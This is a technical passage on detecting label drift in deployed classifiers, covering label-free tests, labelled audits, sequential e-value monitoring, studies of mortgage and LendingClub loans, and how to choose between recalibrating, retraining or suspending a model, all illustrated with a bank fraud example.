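Methods for detecting label drift differ mainly in how many new labels they need. Those that need none are practical to run every day, but they can miss a change completely, so operators also have to collect some current labels from time to time.

### Tests that need no new labels

The simplest test compares how often the classifier predicts each label before and after a possible change. The bank's classifier flagged 8.25% of old applications held out from training, and it now flags 18%. With 1,000 applications in each group, the difference is more than six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller changes take more data to detect. If the base rate rose from 5% to 8%, the share flagged would rise only to 10.2%, and the bank would need about 3,500 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change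 at the 5% significance level.

The test is valid under label shift because, as Lipton and colleagues proved under the conditions described earlier, the share of flags changes if and only if the base rate does. They also proved a weaker result for any kind of shift, which is that a fixed classifier's predictions keep the same distribution if its inputs do. The converse is false because different input distributions can produce the same share of flags. The table shows what the bank can conclude, leaving aside software faults and the 5% false-alarm rate.

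| | If any change is a label shift | If the change could be of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The base rate has changed | The inputs have changed, but the scores may still be right |
| No alarm | Any change in the base rate is probably too small for this sample to detect | The scores may still be wrong, for example because the definition changed |

Lipton and his co-authors tried the test on images of handwritten digits. They removed some of the fives from the training and validation images but not from the test images, trained a small network, and compared its outputs on the validation and test images. When they removed no fives, the test gave false alarms at the intended rate. When they removed half of them, it detected the shift more often than a leading method that compares the images directly, and almost as often as a test that used the true labels. The test also became more sensitive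 as the network improved.

With enough data, the test detects changes too small to matter. Given a million old and a million new applications, it would usually detect a rise in the base rate from 5% to 5.15%. A score of 30% should then be 30.7%, which is hardly worth correcting. An operator should therefore decide in advance how large a change would justify a response.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a test that uses the scores instead of the flags. It measures how much more probable the new inputs are under the newly estimated base rate than under the old one. For a case with score s, the ratio of the two probabilities is

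(π_new / π_old) × s + [(1 − π_new) / (1 − π_old)] × (1 − s)

The test statistic is twice the sum of the logarithms of these ratios. If the class shares have not changed, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of labels minus one. With two labels, it exceeds 3.84 by chance in 5% of samples and 6.63 in 1%. In the simplified version of the bank's classifier, with scores of 42% and 1.6%, the ratio is 2.18 for a flagged application and 0.89 for any other. If the classifier flags 18 of 100 new applications, the statistic is 9.7, so even this small sample is strong evidence of a change.

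In simulations with 1,000 new cases, Saerens and his co-authors got a significant result at the 1% level in all ten runs for each of eight changed class mixes, and in none of the ten runs with an unchanged mix. The smallest change was 10 percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence about smaller shifts.

Like the iterative method, the test depends on calibrated scores. The overconfident classifier described earlier gives flagged applications 60% instead of 42%, so the statistic for 1,000 applications would be about 10 even at the old base rate, causing a false alarm. Comparing the share of applications flagged in each group avoids this problem, because any error the classifier already had affects both groups equally.

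### Comparing the scores with a few new labels

To check the scores, the bank can label a random sample of recent applications and compare the share of frauds with the average score. In one version of the classifier, the average score rose only to 11% when the base rate rose to 20%. If those scores were right, a sample of 100 would contain 11 frauds on average, and 18 or more in only 2.4% of samples. The bank can therefore treat 18 or more frauds as an alarm. At a true rate of 20%, a sample of 100 has a 73% chance of triggering it.

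The number of labels needed grows quickly as the gap shrinks.

| True rate when the average score is 11% | Labels needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 20% | 110 |
| 15% | 520 |
| 13% | 2,000 |
| 12% | 7,900 |

A sample that reveals a gap may be too small to correct it accurately. If 20 of the 100 applications are fraudulent, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 12% to 28%. Even if the change is a pure label shift, the correct value for a score of 30% could be anywhere from 53% to 76%.

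The sample has to be random because the labels a bank normally gets come from unusual cases. Before the shift, 42% of flagged applications were fraudulent. If investigators had labelled only flagged applications and the bank had compared the result with the overall average score of 5%, it would have wrongly concluded that fraud had risen eightfold. A random sample includes applications that the bank rejected, so someone has to investigate those too. The bank can label a larger share of flagged applications than of others, as long as it knows each application's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

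Reviewers also have to apply the current definition. In the earlier example of invented employers, reviewers with last year's instructions would find fraud in 5% of applications, which matches the average score, even though the rate under the new rule is 8%. Having reviewers label each application under both rules helps identify the cause. If the average score matches the fraud rate under the old rule but not under the new one, the changed definition is probably the cause.

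Scores can be wrong even when their average is correct. In the earlier example of students and small traders, a single score of 31% for both groups matched the overall average but was off by 19 points for each group. Checking each group separately would reveal this error, but it requires a separate sample from each group.

### Checking after every label

Labels usually arrive one at a time, and repeating an ordinary significance test after each one adds another chance of a false alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that such tests require a sample size fixed in advance. According to Farran's *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), someone who checks calibration daily at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year, even if the model stays calibrated.

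Several methods published in 2026 avoid this by using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It works like the payout on a one-euro bet at fair odds. A gambler who starts with one euro and keeps making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. An operator can likewise multiply successive e-values, check the product after every label and stop when it passes 20. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

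Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, uses this idea to test a correction the operator has already chosen. The e-value for each new case is the probability the corrected model gave to the label that occurred, divided by the probability the old model gave to it. For the simplified classifier and a correction from a base rate of 5% to 20%, the bank would multiply as follows.

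| New label | Old probability | Corrected probability | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fraudulent | 42% | 78% | 1.83 |
| Flagged, honest | 58% | 22% | 0.39 |
| Not flagged, fraudulent | 1.6% | 7.3% | 4.48 |
| Not flagged, honest | 98.4% | 92.7% | 0.94 |

Choi also approximates the number of labels the test takes as the logarithm of 20 divided by the average growth per label in the logarithm of the product. If the true base rate is 20%, this is about 33 labels, although the actual number varies widely between samples.

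The bank has to choose the correction before it sees the labels used to test it. It can get the 20% figure from the share of flags, an earlier batch of labels or outside knowledge.

A product above 20 is evidence that the corrected scores predict better than the old ones, but not that the correction is the right size. If the true base rate were 12%, a correction to 20% would be too large but still better than no correction, and the product would pass 20 after about 230 labels, by the same approximation.

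It also doesn't show what caused the change. Suppose that 10% of applicants have always invented an employer, that the bank starts to count this as fraud, and that the classifier flags these people no more often than honest applicants. The product would pass 20 after about 30 labels, but the bank would be wrong to adopt the correction, because it would raise the score of flagged applications from 42% to 78% when only 48% of them are fraudulent under the new rule. The share of applications flagged would be a useful clue, because it would still be 8.25%, whereas a label shift to 20% would have raised it to 18%.

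*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) extends the method to other kinds of correction, such as one for a single subgroup, and stresses the same limit on what a crossing can establish. If the product stays below 20, the old scores may still be wrong, because there may be too few labels or the correction may point in the wrong direction. The operator can also set a lower threshold of 1/20. If the corrected scores are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below this threshold, so such a fall is evidence against the correction.

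Choi tested the first version on simulated problems in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. With 50 labels and a fairly large shift, it detected the change in 96.3% of trials, compared with 99.3% for a test designed for exactly 50 labels, so being able to stop at any time lowered detection by only 3 percentage points. When the old model was right, the test gave a false alarm within 200 labels in 3.25% of trials. But when the model's predicted variance had always been half as large as it should have been, the rate rose to 36%. A crossing can therefore reflect an old fault in the model instead of recent drift, which is a reason to check calibration at launch.

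Farran's method, PITMonitor, works without a proposed correction. For each case, it records where the actual outcome fell within the range the model predicted, then tests whether these positions have stopped following their earlier pattern. A model that has been wrong in the same way from the start therefore raises no alarm. On simulated data, PITMonitor detected changes about as often as the best of seven existing detectors, but took much longer when the change affected only some kinds of input.

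### Separating the level from the slope

Once labels show that the scores are wrong, the operator needs to know whether a single factor can correct them all. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) examines this question using American mortgages that borrowers may repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model can underestimate the number of early repayments while still correctly identifying which borrowers are most likely to make them.

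Xu tests the second question separately by taking the month's number of repayments as given. Suppose exactly one of two borrowers repays early, and their odds of doing so were a and b. The chance that it was the first is a / (a + b). Multiplying both odds by 4.75 leaves this fraction unchanged. A common factor cancels in the same way for any number of loans, so which borrowers repay early is evidence about the calibration slope that does not depend on the overall level.

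Xu used data on 1.3 million loans from Freddie Mac, a company that buys and guarantees mortgages. Xu designed the tests on data from earlier years, then applied them to data from January 2016 through August 2025. One model was retrained every January, and the other stayed as it was in 2015. For both models, the test for a changed level raised an alarm in January 2018, while the test for a slope below the accepted minimum never did. Under Xu's scheme, the team should adjust the intercept but does not yet need to review how the scores relate to repayment.

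The separation is imperfect. The level test assumes a slope of 1, but the slopes fitted over the available years were about 0.91 for the retrained model and 0.76 for the frozen one. A more sensitive rule, which looks for any change in slope, also signalled a fall in slope for the frozen model in April 2018. The slope test can also be slow. In simulations, a related version took a median of 45 months to detect a fall from 1 to 0.55.

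Xu's results also show that a monthly dip in the AUROC may mean little. Xu simulated which loans were repaid early, keeping the actual loans and the monthly number of repayments but holding the slope fixed. The simulation reproduced 70% of the variance in the retrained model's monthly AUROC (95% interval: 48% to 100%). Much of the variation would therefore have occurred even if the relation between scores and repayment had not changed.

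### An audit of LendingClub loans

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of evidence in one audit. They trained three types of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016. The recorded default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. They fixed the thresholds and seven decision rules in advance to avoid fitting the interpretation to the results.

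| Layer of the audit | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer performance | The 2013 models on loans from 2013 and 2016 | AUROC 0.007 to 0.017 higher on the 2016 loans |
| Oracle gap | The 2013 models and models trained on 2016 loans, on the same 2016 loans | AUROC of the newer models higher by only 0.008 to 0.016 |
| Calibration | Scores and actual defaults, before and after an intercept correction | Average error cut from 7–8 percentage points to 0.5–3 |
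| Stability of inputs | How strongly each input was associated with default in the two years | Change 2.5 times the random variation for numerical inputs, 1.4 times for categories |
| Positive control | The oracle gap after the researchers altered some of the 2016 labels | Clear response only to the largest alteration, and only with random forests |

The results from the first three layers are consistent. The models ranked borrowers as well as before, and training on 2016 loans improved the ranking very little. Adding a constant to each model's log odds removed 64% to 93% of its calibration error. By the rules fixed in advance, the main problem was a changed base rate. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest that a lender in this position should test recalibration before retraining, but the rules did not include that advice.

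Shoeibi and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. It worsened by 0.047 to 0.049, but this is weak evidence that the models got worse. The score would also have worsened by 0.047 for a forecaster who gave every loan the true default rate for its year, because outcomes are harder to predict when 23% of loans default than when 16% do.

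The positive control measured how large a change the audit could detect. The researchers used a rule based on debt and credit score to change 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of the labels. The oracle gap grew each time, but it clearly passed the threshold only at 9.2%, and only for one of the three types of model. A new definition of default that changed 4.6% of the labels could therefore have gone unnoticed. The models' low AUROC, at most 0.66, partly explains this, because when inputs are only weakly related to labels, changing some labels has little effect on that relation.

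The audit is also weaker evidence for the intercept correction than the large improvement suggests. The researchers chose the constant using the actual 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known when it made those loans. They describe the step as a diagnosis, not a method for use.

Borrowers may not have become riskier. The data set includes only loans that had already ended, and it omits their terms and the date of the last update. If many of the 2016 loans were still running at that date, the data set would leave out borrowers who were still paying and include those who had defaulted early. In that case, the recorded default rate would be too high, and recalibrating to 23.3% would make the scores match the records but overstate the risk for new applicants.

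The same audit found little cause for concern in a second comparison. Models trained on 2013 loans for consolidating debts ranked 2013 loans for paying off credit cards equally well, and the inputs were stable. As in the first comparison, the audit could have missed small changes.

### Keeping a record of changes

The bank could have found the cause of many of these changes by asking the people who made them. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a committee to watch for such changes. The IT department should report any change to systems that supply a model with data, and clinicians should report new guidelines, new note templates and models that have started to behave strangely.

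Their checklist includes the switch to ICD-10 codes and the merger of autism and Asperger syndrome into one diagnosis in the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. It also includes the new billing codes and payment categories that American authorities introduced for sepsis. After that change, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. Both would be expected if hospitals had started giving the diagnosis to milder cases, though an analyst who saw only the case counts might have mistaken the rise for an epidemic.

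For each change, the operator should record the date, the old and new wording of the definition, the instructions given to reviewers, and the codes and software versions in use, including the version of any language model that assigns labels. Adding a few dozen cases labelled under both the old and the new arrangement makes the record much more useful, because they show which cases the change affects. The record cannot cover changes that nobody noticed, such as reviewers slowly becoming stricter, so the tests are still needed.

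### Matching the response to the evidence

Adjusting the base rate needs no new labels, recalibration needs some, and retraining needs many. The responses also differ in how much evidence they need, and the table lists the evidence that would justify each one.

| Evidence | Response | Has anyone tested the match? |
|---|---|---|
| The share of flags has changed, a label shift is plausible and labels have not arrived | Adjust the base rate | Yes, in simulated label shifts. It made results worse on blood cells whose appearance had also changed |
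| In a random labelled sample, the odds are wrong by about the same factor at every score | Recalibrate the intercept | Yes, on clinical models updated over time |
| The definition has changed, and the errors are concentrated in the cases it affects | Relabel and retrain | Yes, but on artificial changes to explicit rules |
| Reviewers now label old cases differently, although the written rule is the same | Correct the labels and keep the model | No, this follows from what a labelling change is |
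| The ranking has become much worse, or a model trained on current labels ranks much better | Retrain | Partly, by studies that compare retraining with recalibration |
| The errors are large and unexplained, and wrong decisions do serious harm | Suspend use | No |

The choice between recalibrating and retraining has the best evidence. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every method of regular updating was better than not updating. Recalibration did at least as well as refitting the whole model and often needed much less data, because it estimates only one or two numbers. This supports trying recalibration first only when the label still means the same thing. After a definition change, cases with the same old score may need different new scores, which recalibration can't give them.

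Some researchers use a statistical test to choose the response. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a closed testing procedure with four options: no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or new weights for all the inputs. The analyst first tests whether a fully refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the original. If it does, the analyst tests it against each simpler update in turn and keeps the simplest one that fits about as well. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applied this procedure to models that predict death after heart valve implantation, using Dutch registry data.

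The procedure limits the risk of replacing a model because of chance variation. But in the comparison of updating strategies, it never did better than simple recalibration and often needed much more data. It also treats the new labels as correct, so if reviewers started missing frauds, the procedure would favour an update that made the model miss them too.

No study has validated the whole process of going from evidence of label drift to a response. Shoeibi and colleagues say their own advice has this limitation, since the right response also depends on costs that their audit did not measure. An operator can reduce the risk of a wrong response by running the corrected model alongside the old one and checking both against labels from a new random sample before switching.

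Whether to suspend a model depends on what would replace it. Suppose the base rate has risen to 20% and the bank still uses the old scores from the simplified classifier. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the bank accepts everyone anyway, so suspending the model would change nothing. If a miss costs nine times as much, the old scores still lead to the right decisions, as shown earlier. If a false alarm costs 1, the bank's mistakes cost 5,800 per 10,000 applications, compared with 18,000 for accepting everyone and 8,000 for rejecting everyone. Unless its staff could do better by hand, the bank should keep using the biased model while it prepares the correction.
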